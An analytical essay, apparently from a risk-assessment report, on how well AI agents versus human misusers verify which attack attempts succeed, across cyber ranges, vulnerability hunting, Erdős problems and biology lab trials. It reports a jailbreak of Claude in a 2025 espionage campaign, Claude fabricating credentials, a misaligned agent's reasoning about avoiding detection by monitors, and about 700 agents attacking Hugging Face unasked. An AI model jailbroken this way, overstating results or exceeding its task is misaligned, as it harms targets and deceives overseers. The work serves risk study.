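Irregular's formula holds only if the selector recognises every correct attempt. If it accepts only a share *t* of them, the cost of a run must be divided by *pt* instead of *p*. The selector also accepts wrong attempts, in the proportion that the acceptance formula gives. The table accounts for both effects in Irregular's tasks, using the rates that Luo and colleagues measured for agents at the command line (*t* = 90%, *f* = 38%).

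| Task | Cost per success, perfect check | Cost per success, agent's own check | Wrong attempts accepted per correct one, agent's own check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misused cryptography | $224 | $249 | 24 |
| Moving through a network | $965 | $1,072 | 10 |

The agent's poor judgement raises the computing bill by only about a ninth. The main problem is the wrong attempts it would go on to use, shown in the last column.

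Irregular distinguishes two kinds of attacker by how much such failures harm them. Some attack many systems, don't care which they break into, and can try again because a failed attack often leaves the target unchanged and the attacker unidentified. For them, expected cost is nearly all that matters. Others, often working for a state, are after one particular system. A single failure may warn the defenders, close that route for good, or have legal or political consequences. These attackers need a high chance of success within very few attempts, and Irregular says that its measure shouldn't obscure how hard that is.

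The chance that one failure ends the venture, *d*, is near zero for an attacker who tries many targets and may be near one for a spy. A misaligned agent could be in either position. It loses nothing if it fails to find a flaw in downloaded software, but a failed attempt on its developer's own network could expose the agent as well as the attack.

How much a failed attempt on a live network reveals depends on the monitoring. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) let AI agents look for weaknesses in a test version of its own systems, with the same monitoring as the real ones. A basic commercial alerting product raised no alarm at anything the agents did, but a more advanced system flagged some of their behaviour, including repeated attempts. Under the more advanced kind of monitoring, an agent can't raise *k* and keep *d* fixed, because repeated attempts make it easier to detect.

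### Longer attempts

An attacker can also spend money on longer attempts. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports tests in which the institute and Irregular gave models far larger budgets of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) than testers usually allow. Each time the budget doubled, the success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million, and even then an average run cost around $10. A tester who stops early may therefore report a *p* of nearly zero for a task that the model can do.

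The expected cost per success first falls as the budget for each run grows, then rises. It rises because the extra budget lets the model continue runs that are already hopeless, either because it has made a fatal mistake or because it is pursuing an approach that cannot work. A model that could recognise a hopeless run would stop and start again, so part of the rise reflects a failure of self-verification, which the final check does not prevent. A fixed limit on the length of a run is a crude substitute for that judgement. Testers can find the best limit by plotting the cost per success at different budgets, and an attacker with enough practice tasks could do the same.

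### Agents that improve themselves for $36

A reliable check can do more than pick out a success. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, a study led from Princeton University, asked how much better an attacker could make an agent with a small amount of computing and no outside help. The attacker had eight hours on an H100, one of Nvidia's chips for AI. It couldn't consult a stronger model or give the agent hints, and had to rely on feedback from the tasks themselves. Within those limits there were five ways to improve the agent:

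- make more attempts at each task;
- allow more rounds of commands within an attempt;
- have the model read its failed attempt and rewrite its own instructions before the next one;
- train the model on its own successful runs;
- have the model redesign the procedure that the agent follows.

The agent ran on Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open model, and the tasks came from a hacking competition for high school students in which the goal is to find a hidden flag. The agent initially solved 58% of the 36 test tasks in one attempt. The best method, rewriting the instructions after each failure, raised this rate by more than 40% in relative terms, to above 81%, for less than $36. It worked better than simply trying again.

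The flag made these gains possible. An agent that submits a flag finds out immediately whether it is correct, so it can stop at the first success and revise its instructions after a failure. Flags also identify which runs to use for training. Wei and colleagues kept 33 successful runs from a separate set of practice tasks and discarded the failures. An agent that accepted 38% of its failures as successes would have trained on many of them too.

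Capture-the-flag competitions have perfect verifiers, but not all security tasks do, as the reports on curl and the trouble with logic flaws show. Wei and colleagues go too far in saying that security tasks inherently have perfect verifiers.

The study also separates targets that an attacker can reset, such as a program on the attacker's own machine, from targets that keep track of failed attempts, such as a login page that locks the account after several wrong passwords. This is nearly the distinction between private and live attempts. Wei and colleagues allow only one attempt against the second kind of target, so all improvement has to come from practice beforehand. The two cases may also respond differently to longer training, which made the model better at solving the practice tasks on the first try but less varied in what it tried, so it did worse when it had many attempts.

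The study describes its attacker as a person, but that person supplies no security knowledge and doesn't judge the results. A misaligned agent with enough computing power could fill the same role, and it could rewrite its own instructions without access to the model's internal parameters.

### Whether a long plan is on course

Capturing a flag is usually one step in a larger attack. To test longer sequences, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to take over. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. The model completed an average of 22 steps across all ten attempts, so the seven failed attempts averaged about 18. AISI later reported that a newer version of the model finished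 the range in 6 of 10 attempts and also solved a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.

Those 18 steps had worked, but the attempts still failed. An agent with a stolen password can check that it opens an account, but not whether the account will help it reach its target. The test at the end of the range answers that only once the work is over. *RangeFactory* (2026) found a similar difficulty on a much larger scale, with 1,148 simulated networks and one attempt per model at each. The best model failed on nearly half. These failures can't all be attributed to bad judgement about the plan, because the count includes refusals and runs that reached the limit of 300 turns or one hour.

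More computing helps with long attacks as well. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on *The Last Ones* and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, and found no point at which a larger computing budget stopped improving results. Attempts are also inexpensive. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI puts the cost of a 100-million-token attempt at a cyber range at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro.

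By the end of 2026, the strongest models no longer needed many attempts. Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers planned no route through it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, although Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a set-up error gave the model a head start.

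Twelve successes in a row suggest a *p* of at least 78%, and at that rate the choice among attempts hardly matters, whether a human or an AI agent makes it. The conjecture is about tasks where success is rare, and success at a given task may not stay rare for long. Claude Opus 4.6 had turned known Firefox flaws into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the new model succeeded 181 times.

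An intruder on a live network needs to know whether anyone has noticed, and the ranges leave this out. No security team was watching Zero Energy, and in the April tests AISI set no penalty for actions that would have triggered an alert, so a run that would have set off alarms in its first minute could count as a complete success. On a real network, an intruder, whether AI or human, can see that a password worked or that files arrived, but not that a silent alarm has gone off. A human intruder has to guess from experience how much activity will attract notice.

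## Reports of people sifting AI output for the working result

A human selector has little to add when a crash report or a captured flag confirms success, and more to do when no such signal exists or when it covers only part of the work. In the best-documented cases, though, the person who selected the output had usually also chosen the problem and prepared the material. Those two tasks raise the success rate *p*, and a person can be good at them but poor at selecting output.

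### A hundred reports on one piece of code

In May 2025 Sean Heelan, a security researcher, used OpenAI's then-new o3 model to look for flaws in ksmbd, a part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. The model is long out of date, but few people have published such exact counts of the output they sifted. He explains in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* that o3 received source code and wrote a report. It had no tools, so it couldn't run the code to check its findings.

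Heelan had already found one flaw in ksmbd by hand, and he first tested whether o3 could find it too. It was a "use-after-free", in which a program keeps using a piece of memory that it has already given up. He gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code, told it to look for flaws of this type, and asked it to report nothing rather than raise a false alarm. In 100 runs, o3 found the flaw 8 times, found no flaw 66 times and raised a false alarm 28 times. (The printed counts add up to 102.) Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs.

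He then made the task harder by including the code for every command that ksmbd handles, about 12,000 lines. Only 1 run in 100 found the known flaw. But while reading the other reports, he found a similar flaw that he hadn't known about. One connection could log a user off, freeing the memory that held the user's details while a second connection was still using it. He put the ratio of useful reports to noise at about 1 in 50, or two good reports in a hundred runs.

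A run picked at random from those hundred would have had about a 2% chance of containing a useful report. Heelan clearly did much better than that, but he doesn't say how many reports he misjudged, so his *t* and *f* are unknown. He already knew the answer for the known flaw, so only the new flaw tested his judgement. He was unusually well prepared for that one, because he had been studying ksmbd for some time and had already exploited an earlier flaw using the fact that two connections can share a session.

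Even so, he realised from the report on the new flaw that his own proposed repair of the first flaw was inadequate, for much the same reason. When he went back to the first hundred runs, he found that some of their reports had avoided his mistake. He writes that he can't be sure he would have read them carefully enough to notice, because there were so many false alarms. An expert's *t* can therefore fall as the noise increases, even if the expert would recognise any one good report on its own.

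His other contribution was choosing which code o3 saw. It found the known flaw in 8% of runs with the short extract and 1% with the long one, so a good choice of code may have made finding the flaw eight times as likely. He tried to choose the code as an automatic tool might, by starting from one command and following the functions it calls. But he followed them three levels deep because that was how far he had to go to include everything relevant to the flaw, so his choice relied partly on already knowing the answer. The conjecture holds *p* equal, so this advantage doesn't count towards it, although it would count in any realistic comparison between a criminal and an agent.

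A reader objected that language models don't understand code at all. Heelan replied that this hardly matters for finding bugs. If you have some way to verify solutions, he wrote, a model can produce 99% nonsense, because you can filter it out. He compared the method to fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program large amounts of random input until it crashes.

Fuzzing uses crashes to filter results, but in this search Heelan filtered them himself. A year later, the Mythos Preview tests used a memory-error detector for this. Such a detector might also have confirmed Heelan's new flaw, but perhaps not on the first try, because the program misbehaves only when the two connections act at specific moments. An agent that ran one test and saw no crash could have discarded a correct report that Heelan recognised by reasoning about the code.

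### Mathematicians grade 212 answers

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind tried an AI system on 700 problems listed as open in Thomas Bloom's database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The system first checked its own answers in ordinary mathematical language, without a proof assistant. Mathematicians then graded the answers that remained.

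| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Open problems tried | 700 |
| Answers that the AI's own check passed as possibly correct | 212 |
| Answers shortlisted for closer study | 27 |
| Answers too ambiguous to grade | 12 |
| Answers with a definite grade | 200 |
| – flawed | 137 |
| – correct, but missing the intended question | 50 |
| – correct, and answering the intended question | 13 |

Of the 200 answers with a definite grade, 63 (31.5%) were technically correct, but only 13 (6.5%) answered the question Erdős meant to ask. A valid proof can fail to answer that question if, for example, the written problem leaves out a condition that any specialist would assume. The proof may then address only a trivial case.

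Eight of the 13 already had solutions in the literature, which left five that seemed new. The first version of the paper had counted six, but within a week Feng and colleagues reclassified the answer to problem 935 as a rediscovery. By November, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) credited the study with four. Feng and colleagues warn of "subconscious plagiarism", where a model reproduces an argument from its training data without any sign that it has done so. They also suspect that the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than hard.

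The mathematicians therefore supplied three things that the system's own check had not: they found errors in proofs, they knew what the questions were for, and they could search the literature for earlier solutions. Finding errors matters most to a misaligned agent. An agent pursuing its own aim doesn't have to guess what somebody else meant, although it may still misjudge whether an intermediate result will serve that aim. It also doesn't need original methods, because a break-in program that somebody else has already written works just as well unless the target has since been patched.

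So the best figure to use for an agent is probably the 31.5%. The agent's own check passed 212 answers. Twelve were ambiguous, and 137 of the other 200 were wrong. At most 488 other answers were wrong, counting one attempt per problem and leaving out the ambiguous answers, so the check's *f* was at least 22%. That is not far from the 38% that Luo and colleagues measured for agents at the command line. The check's *t* is unknown, because the published grades cover only the answers that it passed.

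The graders were also very unlike typical misusers, because grading research mathematics takes years of training. Most people could not have picked out the 13 good answers among the 212. The study is good evidence that experts can add a lot to an AI system's own check, but it provides little evidence about amateurs.

Since then, mathematicians have used software for much of this checking. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, OpenAI released its Astra model's results on ten open problems in August 2026, each with a certificate from the proof assistant Lean. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom use Lean to confirm every answer on a benchmark of 68 Erdős problems that were open that month. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%).

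Lean would have caught the 137 flawed answers but not necessarily the 50 that missed the point. It checks a proof against a formal statement but doesn't check whether the statement captures what Erdős wanted to know, so somebody has to get the statement right beforehand. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Bloom also chose the problems, from 652 open ones, for their interest and difficulty. People make these judgements once, before the first attempt, and any number of attempts can then use the same check.

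The totals for the Erdős problems are an unreliable measure of the value of human help. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey, takes them from a register that volunteers keep. By the lower of two counts, the register lists 57 contributions in which human involvement was not significant and nobody found comparable earlier work, and 116 in which people and AI collaborated. For another 24, people found comparable work only afterwards. The register doesn't include every attempt, so it can't be used to work out how often people selected the wrong result. Even where human involvement is labelled "non-significant", a person may have decided that the answer was worth reporting.

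### The espionage campaign of 2025

Both of those cases involved honest people working in private, where a wrong choice wasted an afternoon at most. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known malicious case. In mid-September 2025 the company noticed that a group was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations. It attributed the operation with high confidence to the Chinese state. The group had about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

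Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and people the other 10% to 20%. Anthropic's shorter account of the campaign puts the human part at perhaps four to six critical decisions for each intrusion. The full report gives more detail on who did what:

| Part of the operation | Claude | People |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | Little | Chose targets, built the framework, persuaded Claude to help |
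| Finding and exploiting a weakness | 1 to 4 hours of scanning, writing attack code and testing it | 2 to 10 minutes of review, then approval of the attack |
| Using stolen passwords | Tried them and worked out what each one opened | Reviewed them and authorised access to sensitive systems |
| Taking data | 2 to 6 hours of copying and sorting | 5 to 20 minutes of review, then a decision on what to take |

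Claude often overstated what it had found and occasionally made things up. It reported obtaining passwords that didn't work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers therefore had to check all its results carefully, and Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks.

The details leave it unclear how directly this supports the conjecture. False claims about passwords are among the easiest to expose, since anyone can try the password. Claude itself tried passwords for much of the campaign, and it tested its attack code by checking whether the target machine sent a signal back. The report doesn't say how often Claude's claims were false after such a test, or whether a person or the attackers' software caught them. If most of the false claims came from steps where Claude had skipped the test, a program that required a successful login before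 accepting a password would have removed many of them.

Judging whether stolen data was worth having is harder to automate. Claude sorted the data by intelligence value, but people made the final choice, presumably knowing what their superiors wanted. As with the Erdős problems, part of this human advantage comes from knowing someone else's purpose, and an agent that wanted the data for itself would not need that knowledge.

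The attackers may even have made Claude a worse judge. To get around its training against harmful behaviour, they told it they worked for a security company and were testing defences. They also broke the operation into small tasks that looked innocent, so Claude carried them out without seeing the whole malicious plan. A worker who doesn't know what a task is for will find it harder to tell whether the result is useful. A misaligned agent would know the whole plan and wouldn't need to be tricked into taking part. Tricking Claude was a large human contribution to this campaign, but it was separate from the work of selecting which results were useful.

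People stepped in before Claude moved from scouting to attacking, before it used stolen passwords on sensitive systems, and before it took data out. A mistake at any of these points could alert the victim, so the chance *d* that one failure ends the venture is likely to rise there. The timing of the reviews also fits the idea that a scarce human selector is best placed where *d* is highest. But the operators may also have wanted control for other reasons, since a state has to think about whom it is attacking, and an approval isn't always a judgement that something works.

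Outsiders doubted that the operation was as autonomous as Anthropic made it sound. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of St. Gallen, told Live Science (*Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*) that it looked like a hybrid in which people supervised the critical decisions. She found the 90% figure hard to accept, partly because people had to correct passwords that Claude had invented. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many details plausible but thought the overall account was probably overstated. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, considered the attacks themselves trivial but worried that an AI had directed so much of the sequence.

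Mike Bell, founder of the security firm Suzu Labs, saw a tension between the claimed autonomy and Claude's unreliable findings. In SC Media's *Anthropic’s AI disclosure*, he also noted that nobody outside the company had yet confirmed the story, and that a handful of successes among 30 targets is only about 10% to 17%. Such a rate might reflect good defences or a weak attacker. (Bell wrote within a day of the announcement and wondered how anyone had paid for thousands of requests per second. Anthropic corrected that figure to thousands of requests, often several per second.)

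The 80% to 90% figure is also uncertain because Anthropic could see only what passed through Claude. It may have missed anything the attackers did with other tools, including checks on Claude's work. If the critics are right, people did more than Anthropic estimated. But the share of the work people did doesn't show how much their selection mattered. Ten minutes spent rejecting a false result could matter more than four hours spent producing it, and a person could also do half the work without selecting anything.

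The 10% to 17% success rate is for Claude and its human operators together, so the campaign also doesn't show what Claude would have achieved alone. To measure that, one would need the same operation without the reviews, or at least a record of which results the operators rejected and whether they were right.

### Whether attackers still check results by hand

Threat reports from 2026 describe much automated checking but seldom say who did it at each step. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used Claude to write malware, but only 54 (6.5%) had used it to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network. Most of these users were therefore using an AI to prepare tools, and many presumably tested the tools themselves. The accounts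 aren't a random sample, because Anthropic chose those it knew most about.

Meanwhile, some of the more capable groups were automating the tests. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes how APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and validate attack code. Other attackers were trying out agents on deliberately vulnerable practice systems, apparently to make their attack code more reliable before using it. This let them make attempts in private that they would otherwise have made against live targets. A group with suspected links to China used an agent framework called Strix to find flaws and confirm them automatically.

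By September 2026, most of the cyber operations in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) relied on AI to carry out or coordinate the attack. People still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data, as they had in the 2025 campaign, but the technical checks in between had become more automatic.

The clearest example is a Russian-speaking espionage group that had agents test whether security products could detect its malware. If a product detected it, the agents modified the malware, rebuilt it and tested it again until it passed. Other automated workflows sent deceptive emails and watched for the signal that the group controlled a victim's machine. The human operator stepped in mainly to adjust the workflows. Neither the agents nor the operator had to judge whether a new version of the malware worked, because the test against security products decided that. The test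 is imperfect, since a victim's security staff may still notice malware that gets past known products.

Automation also lets attackers search far more material than they could read. A French-speaking criminal in the same report downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and used a program to search them for passwords and access keys that developers had left in the code. Verified findings went straight to a group chat, but the criminal still decided what to do with them.

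The operators in Anthropic's report included two undergraduates at a Chinese university, who had Claude searching for software flaws around the clock. According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, one of their workflows produced more than a dozen "possible" zero-days, or flaws unknown to the software's makers, in a month. The figure doesn't show how many of these were confirmed to be real.

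As recently as September, Google had not seen a fully autonomous attack, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that in November Google found a system that carried out every stage of an intrusion without human involvement. The system compared widely used software before and after each security update to work out which flaw the update had fixed, then wrote an attack for that flaw and ran it, presumably against victims who hadn't yet installed the update. Data that Google found pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites.

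People had built this system and wanted the harm it did, so it is still a case of misuse, but they no longer relied on a person to select the attempts that worked. They didn't need one because running an attack on a website usually shows whether it works, and if it fails, there are many other websites to try. Google's analysts found that such tools trade stealth for speed and leave plenty of traces, which would be a bigger problem for a spy with a single target.

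According to the same report, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days after the makers of PHP, a programming language behind many websites, fixed two flaws on October 21. Most didn't work and were probably written by AI and published without being checked. A criminal who wanted one that worked could have tested them all on a copy of PHP without the fixes.

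## Trials in which novices must judge what the AI tells them

Biology is a hard test of the conjecture's first assumption, that the person can recognise a success. Anyone can find out whether an attack program works by running it on a copy of the software. A protocol, the written instructions for a laboratory experiment, is much harder to test because somebody has to carry it out, which can take weeks and requires equipment, materials and practical skill. Without these, a person can only read the protocol and judge whether it looks right. The security researcher and the mathematicians who picked good results out of AI output had years of training, but many people who might misuse AI in biology have none.

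### Better protocols, but somebody else graded them

The best-known figure in favour of novices comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Non-experts wrote protocols for a virology procedure, some with help from frontier models and some with only the internet. Those with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

The group with models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol, which means its success rate was less than 4.7 times as high. A 10% success rate in the internet group would correspond to about 34% in the group with models, and a 50% rate to about 82%.

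This shows that a model can greatly raise a novice's success rate *p*, but not that the novices knew which protocols were feasible, because other judges decided that. When models write protocols by themselves, the institute has a language model score them from 1 to 10 against a rubric, where a score below 5 means that something essential is missing. The institute then checked the rubric by trying selected protocols in a laboratory. Once experts have written such a rubric, a language model can use it to sort protocols, and an agent with one might well select better than a novice without one.

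### How much a novice's certainty is worth

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring novices' judgement in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments eight sets of tasks to do at a computer, some lasting up to 13 hours. With models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. (The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is again a ratio of odds.)

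About 83% of participants with models tried to verify the output, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared different models' answers. But when they said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for participants without models. Both groups judged their own answers poorly, though the models made people somewhat better at it.

The answers that participants were certain of were right only 45% of the time, which is not much better than their ordinary scores. On five of the question sets, novices with models averaged between 25% and 42%. Accepting an answer multiplies the odds that it is right by *t*/*f*. If being certain of an answer counts as accepting it, this factor was about 2.4 measured against the lowest of those averages and only 1.1 against the highest. It was also about 2.4 for the command-line agents that Luo and colleagues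 tested, which accepted 90% of correct solutions and 38% of wrong ones. The comparison is rough, because the tasks were different and the 45% pools all of the novices' tasks. Still, it gives no reason to think that an untrained person judges biology better than an agent judges its own programs.

The novices often did worse than the models did by themselves. On one test of molecular biology, the models alone scored 49%, human experts 33% and novices with models 25%. Either the novices rejected right answers, or they asked in a way that didn't produce them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that some relied on the models too little, and they found that those who deferred more tended to do better. On most of the tests, most of the novices would have scored higher by copying the best model's answers without judging them.

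The main exception was *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard questions on which novices with models scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that people add something on less structured tasks. The evidence is weak because a few participants found the full questions online.

Defenders could take advantage of a novice's high *f*. According to Zhang and colleagues, refusing a dangerous request often deters people less than giving a plausible but wrong answer, because a refusal is easy to recognise and a determined user then looks elsewhere. A wrong answer may send the user down a dead end, feeling more confident than before. (It would do the same to an honest student whose question happened to look dangerous, and an expert would be more likely to notice.)

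### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI help for novices doing experiments rather than answering questions at a computer. From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked through tasks that model how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. They were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the models' filters against dangerous requests switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks.

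Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with the models cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. With so few finishers, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

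The partial results look better for the models. In the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 69% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference was significant (80% against 63%). The model group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner, and it was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps across the later tasks. Pooling all the results, Hong and colleagues estimate that models make success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the organisation that ran the trial, concludes with "some confidence" that there was no large effect.

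Both groups had a fully equipped laboratory, unlimited attempts and measurements of the samples they handed in. Unlike someone who only reads protocols, they could physically test their work, yet fewer than one in ten completed the sequence.

### Wrong advice or clumsy hands

Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong or incomplete answer. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found better evidence of this in participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They looked at a task in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list and then join them. Choosing the pieces required careful reading of the sequences but no manual skill.

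The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials as having requested the right ones. But many had asked for several pieces, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues counted again, using each person's last attempt:

| Model group, DNA task | People |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
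| Used the right pieces in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

So 31 of the 60 went into their last attempt with a plan that could not have worked, and another 17 had a workable plan but failed to carry it out. On the original count, the success rate at the bench was 12 out of 56, or 21%. On the new one it is 12 out of 29, or 41%. (Even 41% may flatter the others, since people who choose carefully may also have steadier hands.)

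The models often gave wrong advice, although the counts don't separate participants who followed it from those who made their own mistakes. Nearly half of those who requested materials were still using the wrong pieces when they gave up or ran out of time. Participants could have samples analysed within a day, but this probably didn't correct them because a failed experiment doesn't show what caused the failure. A novice whose DNA turns out wrong can blame either the plan or their own technique, and may repeat a hopeless plan more carefully. An expert would have a better idea of where to look for the fault.

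Lack of manual skill played some part. Seventeen people failed despite having a workable plan, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because it is easier to copy a technique than to follow a description of one. People disagree about how much the need for manual skill protects against misuse. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, warns biosecurity professionals against relying on it, arguing that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

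Time could also explain some of the result, since people who were making progress may have needed more than eight weeks. So could the way participants used the models. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, points out in an article by one of the trial's authors that such trials measure a model's ability and its users' skill together, and that many people may be slow to learn how to get the most from AI. In this trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine. But people who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells. The UK AI Security Institute saw the opposite in its own studies, where novices who interacted more with a model were more likely to succeed at hard laboratory tasks. (That could be because persistent people both ask more questions and do better work.)

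Poor selection is therefore one of several plausible reasons for the null result, though researchers have been able to count its effect only in the DNA task. It may matter less with newer models, because novices who can't tell good advice from bad are much less likely to go wrong when nearly all the advice is good. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they found and cope better with badly written questions, so they expect future trials to find a larger benefit.

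### When the laboratory is the selector

Experts, too, can find it impossible to tell by reading which attempt will succeed. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) had AI models write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. A single change can make such a genome useless. The models produced thousands of candidates, and the researchers used software to pick out the most promising. They built nearly 300 of these and tested them on bacteria, and sixteen worked.

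These researchers were specialists who had developed some of the sorting software themselves, and just over 5% of the designs they accepted were viable. Nobody knows how many of the rejected designs would have worked, so the *t* of this selection is unknown. Laboratory tests then identified the viable designs without any theory of why one genome worked and another didn't, since a working virus multiplies in its host.

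If each accepted design has about a 5% chance of working, a laboratory that can test only ten has about a 40% chance of finding at least one that works, and one that can test a hundred has over a 99% chance. Writing another ten thousand genomes would add little to either figure unless the software got better at choosing among them. The relevant number of attempts, *k*, is the number somebody can afford to build and test. As a rough guide to laboratory costs, METR says the trial with 153 novices cost $1.9 million, or about $12,000 a participant, though that included the cost of running a scientific study.

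Better software could replace some of this testing. A filter that doubled the share of viable designs would help about as much as a second laboratory. But *From prompts to genomes*, a paper on AI-designed sequences, points out that a genome can look fluent without being feasible. It adds that comparison with known genomes becomes less informative as designs become more novel, so the filter is weakest on the designs that differ most from natural genomes.

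A laboratory result can also be harder to read than a crash report. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks because everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. Someone must also decide what to test next. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave agents the records of real laboratory projects up to a point where the scientists had made a decision. The best agents interpreted the earlier experiments well but met only about 41% of the criteria for the right next step. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed. A novice working with an agent, unlike an expert, probably couldn't supply such hints.

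### Who has the laboratory

Suppose a novice, an expert and an agent each have a hundred of these filtered designs and no laboratory. If none of them can improve on the filter, each has about a 5% chance of choosing a design that works. If any one of them had a laboratory that could test all hundred, and the skill to run it, that one would almost certainly succeed. In this example, the advantage that the conjecture gives to humans belongs instead to whoever can run the test.

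In practice, people still usually carry out the experiments, because an AI agent needs either them or automated equipment to do so. AI helps even professional scientists less in the laboratory than elsewhere in their research, according to a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT described in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. But experiments take training and equipment, and a novice at home is little more able to do them than an agent is. CSIS groups rogue agents with malicious novices for much the same reason. The genome study needed experts, specially trained models, DNA synthesis and extensive screening, so CSIS finds it hard to argue that either group will soon be able to make biological weapons. It is more worried about well-resourced laboratories and capable insiders, who already have most of what they need.

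For defenders, this makes access to materials and testing more important than whether a person or an AI is choosing among attempts, because neither can use one that nobody can build. CSIS recommends wider screening of synthetic DNA orders, which could stop orders from AI agents as well as from criminals. The US government's updated framework for such screening was due in August 2025 and is still unfinished.

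## An incident in which agents judged their own success

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents at OpenAI worked together for several days. OpenAI had given them a security test, but about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had asked them to. This makes the incident a case of autonomous misalignment. No person told the agents which of their attempts had worked, so they had to judge that themselves.

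Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. The transcripts include the agents' written reasoning, so they are better evidence of what the agents believed than a claim of success at the end of a run.

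### A test with impossible tasks

The test was ExploitGym, in which an agent must use a known software flaw to capture a hidden flag. Starting on July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on it. Each was supposed to work alone, and the company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

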